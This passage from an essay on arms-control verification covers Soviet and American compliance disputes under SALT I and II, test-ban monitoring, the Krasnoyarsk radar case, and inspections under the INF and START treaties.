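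| By the USSR: incomplete dismantling of an ABM site in Montana | One detail of the agreed procedure | Washington showed photographs from before and after |
| By the USSR: large new radars in Alaska, Massachusetts and California | Radars for early warning or tracking can resemble ABM radars | Washington explained their purpose and supplied technical data |

### Disputes about what the sensors could not establish

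In 1973 American satellites found about 150 new silos under construction in the Soviet missile fields. If they were for missiles, they violated the central provision of the Interim Agreement. Moscow said they were hardened control centers for launch crews. The Heritage Foundation notes that they looked suspiciously like missile silos, with the same cylindrical shape, doors designed to blow away and launcher-type suspension. The United States took more than three years to establish what the silos were for, and closed the case in early 1977 after further talks and more intelligence had convinced it that the Soviet account was true.

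The air-defense radar tests were harder to settle. The Soviet Union had deployed the SA-5, a system for shooting down aircraft, around about 110 urban areas. If its radars could also guide interceptors against ballistic missiles, the country might have had the beginnings of a nationwide missile defense. The ABM Treaty therefore prohibited testing air-defense equipment "in an ABM mode". In 1973 and 1974, American sensors detected signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking ballistic missiles in flight.

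Moscow replied that the treaty did not restrict radars used for range safety or for taking measurements. The United States had said much the same in an April 1972 statement, and Graybeal conceded that it "may have hurt us". The radar activity stopped shortly after Washington complained. The Heritage Foundation points out that the Soviet Union had by then run more than a dozen tests, perhaps enough to learn what it wanted. The State Department answered that a working missile defense would have needed far more testing and visible changes to the rest of the system, neither of which had followed. If that was right, the possible harm was limited, but the purpose of the original tests remained uncertain.

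The intent behind concealment was similarly hard to judge. The State Department reported that Soviet concealment around strategic weapons programs grew substantially in 1974, though never enough to prevent verification, and that by early 1975 it no longer seemed to be expanding. Critics asked whether this meant that the existing concealment had continued. They cited reports of canvas and planking over submarine work at Severomorsk, in the Arctic. Moscow called this a long-standing construction practice, which the agreements allowed.

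The United States also had to defend its use of covers. Since 1962 its crews had put shelters of 300 or 700 square feet over Minuteman missile silos to keep out the weather. In 1973 they began using prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet, with four to twelve in place at any time. The Soviet Union objected that these were deliberate concealment, and Graybeal considered this the only legitimate Soviet complaint. The United States maintained that the shelters were legal, but it reduced them by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. The Soviet Union removed a large net it had hung over a test silo, while insisting that the Interim Agreement did not apply there.

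The clearest Soviet breach was a failure to dismantle old missile launchers on time, which did not result from vague wording or poor sensors. When a new missile submarine began sea trials, the Soviet Union had four months to dismantle the older launchers it replaced. By early 1976 the Soviet Union should have dismantled 51 launchers but had not finished 41 of them. It admitted this before Washington could complain, blamed technical problems, and promised to finish by June 1 and to send no more such submarines to sea until it had. The State Department reported that the Soviet Union kept both promises, but the columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote that the work continued until October.

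Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the SCC's procedures, and the only violation he knew of. Crews had already disabled the old launchers, and McCrory had no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had more operational launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed. When Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether missing the deadline was at least a technical breach of the agreement itself, McCrory left the question to lawyers.

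American counting was not perfect either. In 1975, US intelligence expected Moscow to report six submarine launch tubes above the 740 mark. The Soviet side reported 23, and American analysts then confirmed the Soviet figure. They had known about the submarines but misjudged how many had gone to sea.

The same rule caused a dispute in 1978, when some Defense Department analysts counted 64 Soviet missile submarines against a limit of 62, according to Time magazine's *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*. The Carter administration answered that the extra boats had not yet begun sea trials. Both sides could see the submarines but disagreed about when a submarine starts to count toward the limit.

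### The 1978 compliance report and its critics

On February 28, 1978, the Carter administration sent the Senate a public report on these complaints. Buchheim later summarized the government's position that in every case either the Soviet Union had stopped the questionable activity or new information had removed the concern, and that nothing had affected the strategic balance.

One critic quoted in the Time article called the report a "whitewash". Garn (1979), a Utah senator, went further, as the title of his speech indicates: *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*. Melvin Laird, defense secretary when the agreements were signed, wrote in Reader's Digest that the Soviet Union had violated them repeatedly and flagrantly. Graybeal thought Laird had "stretched the facts considerably".

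The critics had good reason to distrust the source. The administration was negotiating SALT II and needed the Senate's approval, so it had an interest in showing that the Soviets had complied. The Ford administration had also been concerned about public opinion. When the Defense Department prepared an unclassified account of SALT compliance in January 1976, President Ford noted that it "may answer responsible critics", according to *SALT Compliance* (Connor, 1976). Outsiders couldn't check the evidence. According to SIPRI, Carter became the first president to publicly acknowledge photographing Soviet territory from satellites in 1978, and even then the government did not release the pictures.

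Some of the report's explanations left room for doubt. In 1975 American satellites detected unusually strong infrared radiation from the western Soviet Union, which led to speculation that the Soviets were trying to blind them with lasers. The U.S. government blamed fires at broken gas pipelines. The Heritage Foundation objected that the radiation was 10 to 1,000 times as intense as that from a missile launch or a natural fire, but it also noted, against its own case, that the sources did not match any known Soviet laser sites.

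Its study, written to challenge the administration, is most useful for conceding that the SS-19 violated only the unilateral American statement and that the 150 disputed silos were unlikely to hold illegal missiles. Its main argument is that Moscow exploited every loophole, and that this revealed something about Soviet intentions even where no violation occurred. Graybeal would have agreed with part of this. He told the senators that the "spirit of the agreement" was an American invention and that only the text mattered to Moscow.

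*Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* argues that Soviet deception and concealment undermined any idea of good faith, and accuses the administration of contradicting itself about whether SALT relied on trust. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979) considers trust irrelevant, because states verify agreements precisely when they don't trust each other. The record fits this view better. The Soviet Union disclosed little beyond what the text required, yet as far as American sensors could detect, it kept to the limits on launchers.

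A less flattering explanation for this is that SALT I may have tested both sides' willingness to comply only lightly, since it let them build bigger missiles with more warheads. Graybeal did not believe that the Soviet Union would sign an agreement it would have to break to reach its military goals.

### SALT II, encrypted signals and the SS-25

President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in June 1979. The treaty set a common ceiling on missile launchers and heavy bombers, which was to fall to 2,250. Warheads were hard to count from space, so if a side had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, the treaty counted every launcher of that type as carrying them.

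The Senate never approved SALT II, and Carter stopped seeking its approval after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments nevertheless said they would respect the treaty's main limits. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* describes how this "interim restraint" became open-ended after talks on a replacement collapsed. The United States abandoned the limits in 1986. Because the limits rested only on a political promise in these years, calling Soviet breaches "violations" is somewhat misleading.

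Verifying limits on the quality of missiles required readable telemetry. According to SIPRI, the Soviet Union began encrypting telemetry from its missile tests in the mid-1970s, after learning through espionage how much American satellites could intercept. SALT II permitted encryption except where it impeded verification of the treaty, which SIPRI describes as an attempt to have it both ways. The treaty did not specify which measurements had to remain readable, so each side could decide whether the other was hiding too much.

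Graybeal defended the vagueness. He argued that listing the signals the United States needed would have revealed which ones it could read, and that a precise definition would have made it easier for the Soviet Union to design around the rule. He had a point, but the vagueness also made the rule impossible to enforce. In January 1984 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking it. The text was ambiguous partly because the sensors were secret, so drafting and monitoring can't always be separated as causes of a dispute.

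SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM, and the Soviet Union used its allowance for the SS-24. It described the SS-25, a mobile missile, as a modernized version of the older SS-13, which was legal if the throw-weight differed by no more than 5 percent. The United States thought the new missile could lift far more than the old one, but the Soviet Union disputed the American figures for the SS-13. American satellites could see the SS-25 and its bases, but settling the argument meant comparing the throw-weights of two missiles, one dating from the 1960s. A 1987 Heritage Foundation paper ranked the SS-25 among the most serious Soviet violations, along with the large radar at Krasnoyarsk. It also reported that analysts were still unsure whether the missile carried more than one warhead.

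### Test bans watched from afar

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, also called the Partial Test Ban, has an even better record on its main provision. Nobody has shown that the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain deliberately tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, in space or under water after it took effect. Such a test produces a bright flash, pressure waves and radioactive debris that drifts across borders. The three governments also gave up little by complying, because they could still test underground. France and China, which had not joined, tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

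One event may be an exception to this record. On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, registered a double flash over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces this pattern because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela satellites had previously recorded 41 double flashes, all from nuclear tests. But this satellite was old, and the readings from its two light sensors did not match in the usual way. Aircraft sent to collect debris found none.

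A White House panel led by MIT professor Jack Ruina concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from an explosion. It suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight. Many American intelligence analysts disagreed, and the Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds that seemed consistent with a test. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that traces of radioactive iodine in Australian sheep also supported a test. Israel is the main suspect, possibly with South African help. Both countries had joined the treaty, and neither has admitted to a test. The evidence for an explosion now looks stronger than the panel allowed, but there is still no official finding, and the treaty provided no body to make one.

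The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further by banning nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. Its organization in Vienna runs the International Monitoring System, planned as 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect vibrations in the ground and ocean and low-frequency sound in the air, and they collect radioactive particles and gases. This monitoring is remote, but it is not strictly national technical means, because many states host the stations and all members can see the data.

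The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield of less than a kiloton and took place before many of the stations were in place. Seismic signals quickly showed that there had been an explosion, but the network could less reliably prove that it was nuclear. Two weeks after the 2006 test, a station in Canada picked up radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from underground nuclear explosions. The network found none after the 2009 test, and in 2013 the xenon took 55 days to reach a station in Japan.

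Seismic monitoring detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but North Korea announced them and wanted the world to notice. A state trying to hide a test could set off a small explosion inside a large underground cavity, which muffles the vibrations. Seismologists call this decoupling and estimate that it weakens the signal by a factor of about 70 in the best conditions for concealment.

In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and had used decoupling to conceal it. China denied the charge. Robert Floyd, who heads the test ban organization, responded that its network had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear weapon test. Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, then cited a magnitude 2.75 event, recorded by a station in Kazakhstan,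 that he placed at China's Lop Nur test site. Floyd's organization confirmed that the station had recorded two events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the level of about 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can reliably detect a test, and the data were not enough to establish their cause.

A rough calculation shows why the two positions are compatible. For explosions in hard rock at the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, seismologists found that magnitude is about 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT. If a cavity had weakened the signal by a factor of 70, the yield would have been nearly 400 tonnes. A tremor of this size could therefore be a modest conventional explosion or a concealed nuclear test, or it could be a small earthquake. No member can request an inspection of the site until the treaty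 enters into force, and China and the United States are among the states that have signed but not ratified it.

### Silos and warheads

Remote monitoring worked best against weapons that had to pass through several visible stages. The Mershon Center points out that a new weapon goes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and that American sensors had some chance of detecting all but the first. If the chance was 0.5 at each of the other four stages, a secret program would go undetected with probability 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. The stages aren't fully independent, but the calculation helps explain why a secret fleet of missile submarines was never a very plausible threat.

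Paul Bennett observed in an opinion article defending SALT II that critics generally skipped over the counting of launchers because satellites did it so well. He overstated what the cameras could do when he wrote that they could make out details as small as a golf ball, which is well below the practical limit of 10 to 15 centimeters. But the critics' arguments mostly support his point about counting, since they concentrated on missile size, radar tests, covers and signals.

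The count became less reliable as weapons became smaller and more mobile. The Heritage Foundation pointed out in 1987 that satellites tracking the SS-20, a mobile missile 56 feet long, were counting canisters and the garages that housed them. Estimates of spare missiles ranged from one to five per launcher. American analysts knew where the silos of the much larger SS-18 were, but they were unsure whether the missile carried ten warheads, fourteen or more.

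Russian disclosures later provided a partial check on these estimates. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986, about 12,000 more than Western analysts had generally believed. No comparable number of hidden silos has been found.

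## The Krasnoyarsk radar

Most SALT I disputes were about loose wording or intentions that photographs could not reveal. The large radar that the Soviet Union began building in central Siberia in the early 1980s was a simpler case, because satellite pictures were enough to show that it broke the ABM Treaty. Moscow denied this for six years, then admitted it and agreed to tear the radar down. Soviet documents have since revealed some of what officials knew and intended, which is rare in compliance disputes.

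### A radar in the wrong place

The treaty required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outward. This rule was aimed at large phased-array radars, which use flat banks of fixed antennas to steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. On the border, such a radar can give warning of an attack but can no longer track the warheads once they have passed over it. A radar deep inside the country, facing across it, could track them much closer to their targets and send the tracking data to interceptor missiles.

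*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, which Colin Powell sent to President Reagan in July 1988, included a staff paper explaining why the rule mattered. Radars of this size take years to build, so an illegal one would warn the other side that a nationwide missile defense might be coming. Legal and policy experts from all the agencies involved agreed that the ban was essential to the treaty.

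The Soviet site near Abalakovo, a small town north of the city of Krasnoyarsk, broke the rule in both its location and its direction. American photo analysts described it in the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984). The nearest border, with Mongolia, was about 760 kilometers to the south. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, the antennas pointed away from that border, 40 degrees east of north, across about 4,000 kilometers of Soviet territory.

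The Soviet defense of the radar relied on a statement attached to the treaty that allowed large phased arrays in the interior if they were for tracking objects in outer space.

### Two years of unnoticed construction

American analysts identified the radar in July 1983. By then the frame of the transmitter building was complete, and workers had filled about three-quarters of its face with antenna modules.

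Sources disagree about when construction began. The Los Angeles Times wrote in October 1989 that it had started "a decade ago", which would mean 1979. That is probably too early, because the Soviet government approved the plan for this group of radars only in September 1979, according to Pavel Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). Mind.ua's *Stopping Missiles in the Air* dates approval of this station's documents to 1980.

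The photo analysts worked out a better start date by comparing the half-built transmitter with earlier radars of the same family. It was about as far along as the Pechora transmitter, in the far north, had been after two and a half years of work, and the Sary-Shagan transmitter, in Kazakhstan, after two. Counting back from July 1983 puts the start of construction in the first half of 1981, which implies that the radar went undetected for two to two and a half years.

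This estimate could be off by some months. The comparison used pictures taken after July 1983, which would shorten the lag a little. Podvig also dates the start of work at Pechora about a year later than the American analysts did, perhaps because they counted from the first ground clearing.

Analysts missed the project for two years, a long time given that its receiver building was to be 86 meters high. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributed the delay to cloud and the long Arctic night. Clouds did hide the receiver building in the first picture, but Abalakovo is well south of the Arctic Circle, and two summers had passed since construction began. Analysts may also have had little reason to search the interior, since the legal sites for early-warning radars were all on the periphery. As in the earlier example of the facility in a remote area, a right to send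 inspectors would not have helped until someone had located the site.

### What the photographs settled

Neither government disputed where the radar was or which way it faced. The photographs showed that its antennas would tilt back 20 degrees from the vertical, like those of the other radars in its family, which the analysts believed were for early warning. Battle-management radars near Moscow, which track warheads for a missile defense, tilted 25 degrees, and a radar for guiding interceptors tilted 30. Older Soviet radars for tracking satellites used several faces, at angles from 20 to 80 degrees, to follow objects across the sky. The Krasnoyarsk radar had no such set of faces, so its design fitted early warning better than space tracking.

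The United States raised the radar with the Standing Consultative Commission in 1983. Gertz (1985), in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, described the exchange from a leaked secret report. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked for construction to stop while the two sides discussed the radar. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would follow manned Soviet spacecraft and other objects in space. Ellis replied that the radar's location and orientation would prevent it from observing Soviet spacecraft being launched, entering orbit or landing. It would, however, fill an obvious gap in the Soviet early-warning network.

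The Soviet explanation was partly true. Podvig thinks the radar would certainly have done some space tracking, as Soviet early-warning radars generally did. But it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and at Gabala in Azerbaijan, so he concludes that it should have counted as an early-warning radar under the treaty.

Satellites could not establish whether the Soviet Union also meant to use the radar for missile defense. The radar violated the treaty either way, because the treaty prohibited both early-warning and missile-defense radars at that location, but its intended use greatly affected how dangerous the violation seemed.

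The Defense Department emphasized that such radars could take longer to build than any other part of a nationwide defense. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* attributed "clear ABM battle-management capabilities" to the Krasnoyarsk radar, although it also described the radar as almost identical to those at Pechora and Lyaki. Those stood near the border, where early-warning radars were legal, so the design alone was weak evidence of a plan to defend the interior. Twenty senators later made a stronger case in a letter to Reagan. They wrote that the radar was near important missile fields and that building it so far inland had reduced Soviet warning time by at least six minutes, which was hard to explain if its purpose was early warning.

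The CIA was less sure. Gordon (1986) reported in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* that the agency's analysts disagreed about how well the radar would suit a missile defense. Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, told Congress that large fixed radars were vulnerable to direct attack and that nuclear explosions might also disrupt their signals. A defense that depended on a few of them might not be worth having. More photographs of the site could not have settled how useful the radar would be, because that depended on what else the Soviet Union would build and how its forces would fight.

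The Reagan administration said in 1984 that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation and dropped the qualification in February 1985. In February 1987 the Senate voted 93 to 2 for a resolution that called the radar a clear violation and urged Moscow to dismantle it, as Reagan later recalled in a message on Soviet noncompliance.

### Photographs and visitors in 1987

In April 1987 Jane's Defence Weekly published a satellite image of the radar from a Swedish company that sold such images. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), the image appeared to confirm the American charge. Until then the public had mostly had to rely on the US government's account of what its satellites had seen, as it had in the disputes of the 1970s.

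In September 1987 the Soviet Union let American visitors into the radar site. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) lists three Democratic congressmen, four congressional staff members and two outside scientists. They spent about four hours in the two main buildings, took about 1,000 photographs and more than two hours of video, and brought home samples of the concrete. One of the congressmen, Thomas Downey, thought an American inspector would have condemned the construction.

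The visitors found no walls reinforced to withstand a nuclear blast, which was evidence against the idea that the radar was for fighting a nuclear war. They also judged it to be at least two years from completion, although American officials had expected it to be operating by 1987 or 1988.

In *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman was struck that the visitors had found no antennas inside and no equipment for sending or receiving radar signals. This is hard to reconcile with the photo analysts' account of workers installing modules across the transmitter's face in 1983. The modules may have been empty frames, or somebody may have removed the equipment. Zimmerman noticed cables that looked roughly cut and screw holes that looked used, and wondered whether the Soviet Union was still building the radar or had begun to take it apart. Corrugated metal now covered the receiving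 antenna's face and would have blocked its signals, but a French satellite photograph from late 1986 seemed to show a covering that radar waves could pass through.

The visit therefore showed how much equipment the buildings contained that week, which satellites could not show. It didn't establish what had been there a year earlier. The hosts had chosen the date and allowed wide but not unlimited access, and they had known for four years that Americans were interested in the site. A short-notice inspection under treaty rights would have provided better evidence.

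The visitors also made a legal error when they announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", because it was unfinished and so not yet deployed. Zimmerman pointed out that the treaty explicitly covered radars under construction. The State Department said the visit had not changed its view. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* said the shoddy workmanship was less interesting than Moscow's decision to let anyone see it.

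### Why the Soviets built it inland

Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms issues for the Communist Party's Central Committee, had already conceded the legal point in an internal note of December 24, 1986, which the National Security Archive has published. He wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward to cover the northeastern direction of missile attack. He added that Moscow had repeatedly told the Americans the station was for monitoring space, and that they did not accept this. His description of the radar matches the American photo analysts' assessment from three years earlier.

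According to Podvig's history, older Soviet radars covered most approaches to the country but not the northeast, from which American submarines in the Pacific could fire. The Krasnoyarsk radar, one of a series of larger radars added by the 1979 plan, was supposed to fill this gap. A legal site for it would have been in the far north or east, where the ground is permanently frozen.

According to Mind.ua, a Ukrainian news site, planners considered sites near Norilsk and Yakutsk but rejected them after struggling to build at Pechora. The General Staff then approved a site farther south. The account may overstate the merits of the alternatives, since Yakutsk is several hundred kilometers from the sea. But construction trouble is a plausible answer to the senators' question about the lost six minutes. The planners seem to have accepted a worse radar because it was much easier to build. Podvig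 writes that they hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying it as a space-surveillance radar.

If so, the Soviet Union broke the treaty to save money and effort. One American official told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets could have built the radar on the periphery "at somewhat higher cost", and the newspaper wrote in an editorial that two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the job legally. The same official concluded that the treaty had "low priority to the Russians". This explanation doesn't require a secret plan for a nationwide defense, though the documents don't rule out that some officers saw a second use for the radar.

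The gap may not have been worth closing. Podvig notes that the only American missiles that could exploit it were Trident I submarine missiles, which were not suited to destroying Soviet missiles in a first strike. A Russian commentator interviewed by the state news agency Sputnik (2017), however, called the gap serious. Russia built a new early-warning radar at Yeniseysk, near the old site, and put it on combat duty in December 2017. This was legal because the United States had left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

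### Thule and Fylingdales

Moscow made a counter-charge about two large American phased-array radars, one in service at Thule, in Greenland, and the other planned for Fylingdales, in northern England. Neither place is on the periphery of American territory. The National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* reproduces a memo, signed in November 1987, in which six senior Soviet officials argued that the treaty forbade both radars.

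Washington answered that it was only modernizing early-warning radars that had stood in both places before 1972, and that the treaty restricted only future deployments. The Soviet side considered the phased arrays new radars. Radars of the same type in the United States had, according to the memo, characteristics similar to those of missile-defense radars. Zimmerman, who accepted that Krasnoyarsk was a violation, thought Thule was "almost surely" one too. The planned radar at Fylingdales would not even stand on the same spot as the old one.

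The Soviet complaint was stronger than American officials acknowledged. If replacing an old radar with a much more capable one of a different design counts as modernization, the limit on new radars means little at any site that already had a radar in 1972. But the American radars posed less of the danger that the limit was meant to prevent. They were thousands of kilometers from the cities and missile fields for which they provided warning, so they were poorly placed to guide interceptors during the last part of a warhead's flight. The Krasnoyarsk radar was much closer to the missiles that a defense might protect.

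Both governments knew what the American radars were and where they were located, but disagreed about whether the treaty exempted them, so better sensors could not have resolved the argument.

### The long route to an admission

The Soviet Union made several offers to settle the dispute. It proposed in the Standing Consultative Commission that each side accept the other's radars, but the United States refused. In the summer of 1987, Zimmerman reports, it suggested through the Danish press that it could limit the electricity supply at Krasnoyarsk and let inspectors check periodically that the radar could track only satellites. The United States did not respond. The congressional visitors heard another offer, to suspend work at Krasnoyarsk if work at Fylingdales stopped.

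The November 1987 memo proposed mothballing all three radars. As a last resort, the officials would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. That condition shows that they wanted to keep the United States in the treaty, which was an obstacle to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop a defense against missiles, partly in space. By violating the treaty, the Soviet Union had given its American opponents a reason to abandon it.

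Powell's paper mentions hints that Moscow would remove the radar as part of a new treaty on strategic forces. In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar equipment if the United States committed itself to the ABM Treaty. The Reagan administration refused to give anything in return for ending a violation, but it had to decide what to do if the violation continued.

Officials considered calling the radar a "material breach", meaning a violation of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. International law would then let the United States suspend some or all of the treaty. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that key agencies favored the step three to two. According to Powell's paper, opponents argued that nobody had a response ready. No agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and declaring a breach without acting on it might look weak. By then the United States had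 been complaining about the radar for almost five years.

At a review of the ABM Treaty in Geneva late that summer, the Soviet delegation again refused to dismantle the radar. The United States replied that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviets did so, and that it might declare a material breach (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). In September a Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, proposed turning the site into an international space research center. The American official he met answered that the United States mainly wanted the radars gone (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum for the Record*, 1988).

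In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, finally told the US secretary of state, James Baker, that Moscow would dismantle the whole station. On October 23 he told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders, who had needed time to learn the truth.

This can explain only part of the delay. Katayev had written his note almost three years earlier, and Shevardnadze himself had signed the November 1987 memo. The memo called "all other" American accusations biased and untrue, which suggests that its drafters already knew the radar accusation was different. The CIA said that Soviet officials had been indicating for several years that the radar was a violation, according to a statement quoted in the Congressional Record's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions*.

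Sputnik reports that the Soviet Union suspended the project in 1987 and dismantled the radar in 1989. The second date is probably the year of the decision to dismantle it, since Shevardnadze was still discussing the future cost of demolition in late October. Some Soviet citizens were angry at the waste. One complained, in a letter published by The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, that the Americans had not given up their radars in Greenland and Britain in return. Another, a construction engineer, called the demolition a crime.

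### How much the violation mattered

In *Krasnoyarsk radar*, published in the Christian Science Monitor in April 1985, the physicist Michael Lewis argued that the treaty had worked as intended, because the violation became visible long before it could matter militarily. The dates mostly support him. Podvig's history implies that the similar radar at Pechora took about nine years from the start of construction to operation. A detection lag of two to two and a half years is about a quarter of that time. Even a finished radar would have needed interceptors and other radars before it could defend anything, and satellites could have detected those too.

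Still, the margin was smaller than it should have been because, as Powell's paper notes, construction had already used up some of the warning time. The Soviet Union made no serious effort to hide the site. A state that had built smaller or disguised buildings might have gained more time.

Lewis also thought that detecting a violation was not enough, and the record on responding to this one is worse. Construction continued for about four years after Ellis asked the Soviet Union to stop. The Los Angeles Times observed in 1985 that the administration had publicly accused Moscow of violations but had "done nothing" about them. Colin Gray, who advised the government on arms control, thought it had "no business" negotiating new agreements without a policy for dealing with Soviet cheating on the old ones. Some Pentagon officials wanted the United States to commit offsetting violations.

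The pressure eventually contributed to the Soviet decision to remove the radar. Shevardnadze told parliament that the radar had made the United States wary of further agreements, and that removing it would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to a treaty on strategic arms. But this wariness was a penalty only if Soviet leaders wanted those agreements. It seems to have had little effect before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and even under him the United States signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 with the radar still standing. In the earlier model's terms, the chance of detection had been high, but the Soviet officials who chose the site could reasonably have expected to lose little by being caught.

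On-site inspection would probably not have shortened the dispute much, because both governments knew the essential facts by the end of 1986 and bargaining over a remedy delayed the outcome. Inspections might have been more useful to the American officials who disagreed about the radar's purpose, since inspectors with regular access would have seen what equipment was being installed and whether crews were strengthening the buildings against attack.

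A third view was that the violation never mattered much. The Federation of American Scientists described the radar as "a single enormous and vulnerable radar of disputable purpose" and thought it posed no threat to an American deterrent with 5,000 warheads on submarines. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, conceded in 1985 that Soviet noncompliance had not yet harmed American security. Gates's doubts about the radar's vulnerability, the unprotected buildings and Podvig's low estimate of the gap it was to fill all support the view that the radar had little military value.

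The Federation judged the evidence less well. It thought that few, if any, of the American charges could be proven, but the satellite evidence for this one was correct. It also judged the radar mainly by what that radar could do on its own. A government that tolerates one illegal radar because it is harmless has a weaker case against a second, and the rule was meant to stop construction before the two sides had to argue about how many radars would amount to a defense.

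## The record of agreements with on-site inspection

In September 1987, American congressmen toured the Krasnoyarsk radar at Moscow's invitation. Three months later, the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers and gave American inspectors a legal right to enter Soviet missile bases. START in 1991 and New START in 2010 extended inspections to long-range nuclear forces. Most of the evidence on what inspectors can achieve comes from these three treaties and from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected civilian nuclear plants for decades.

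### Counting missiles under the INF Treaty

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other lists of their missiles, launchers and sites, which inspectors then checked. Inspections began on July 1, 1988, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official American history. Over the next 60 days, American teams of ten could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites. Escorts met each team at an agreed airport and stayed with it throughout.

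The inspectors mostly counted items and measured them with tape measures. In those two months they recorded 7,681 declared items, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and confirmed the standard length, diameter, height and weight of each type of missile and launcher. They did not decide whether the other side was complying; in an account from the National Academies Press, an official of the American inspection agency said he recorded his findings and left the wider judgment to Washington.

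The two superpowers had never inspected each other on this scale. An agreement that let 35 states observe one another's large military exercises led to only five inspections in 1987. The INF Treaty allowed more than 340 in its first full year. Disarmament Diplomacy, a specialist journal, counted 1,391 by the time inspections ended in 2001, 851 of them American and 540 Soviet or Russian.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. In the first three years, 129 American teams inspected this destruction, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both sides could keep the warheads and guidance systems, so inspectors confirmed only that the missiles were destroyed.

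The United States stationed monitors at the gate of Votkinsk, a Soviet plant near the Urals that had assembled the banned SS-20 and also produced the permitted SS-25. Woolf notes that satellites could not watch such plants all the time or easily tell which vehicles were carrying restricted missiles. Up to 30 Americans therefore lived nearby and kept watch around the clock. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, they did this without entering the plant. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a monitored gate, where the Americans could measure it, weigh it or, if necessary, X-ray it. Soviet monitors had similar rights outside a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

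### Tracking long-range missiles

A total ban is easier to check than a numerical limit. Once the Soviet Union had finished destroying its SS-20s, finding even one would have shown a violation. Finding an SS-25 did not in itself show a violation of START, which allowed mobile missiles as long as their warheads stayed within the limits. Inspectors had to help count the missiles, even though they could move by road.

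START therefore tracked each mobile missile from production to elimination. Monitors counted missiles as they left the factory, and both sides kept a shared list of serial numbers. A party had to give at least 24 hours' notice before moving a missile to another site. After launchers had left their base for an exercise, inspectors could check that the same missiles had returned. The owner could remove a missile from the count only by eliminating it under set procedures. Woolf thinks the Soviets could still have hidden some missiles with a determined effort, but mixing them with the declared force would have been risky.

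The treaty also replaced SALT II's vague rule on telemetry. The parties agreed not to encrypt the signals from almost all their missile tests, and they exchanged tapes of the data.

START allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year: 15 to check data or suspect sites, 10 to count warheads, and 3 at sites that no longer held weapons. New START cut the total to 18 but let inspectors check a base's missiles and count warheads during the same visit. Russia also had fewer sites to inspect, perhaps 34 instead of 60, so under both treaties the United States could make about one visit a year for every two sites.

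Warhead counts became more exact under New START. START had assigned one number of warheads to each type of missile, whereas New START required each side to declare the number on every individual missile. Inspectors chose one missile per visit and counted its warheads, each of which the host could hide under its own cover.

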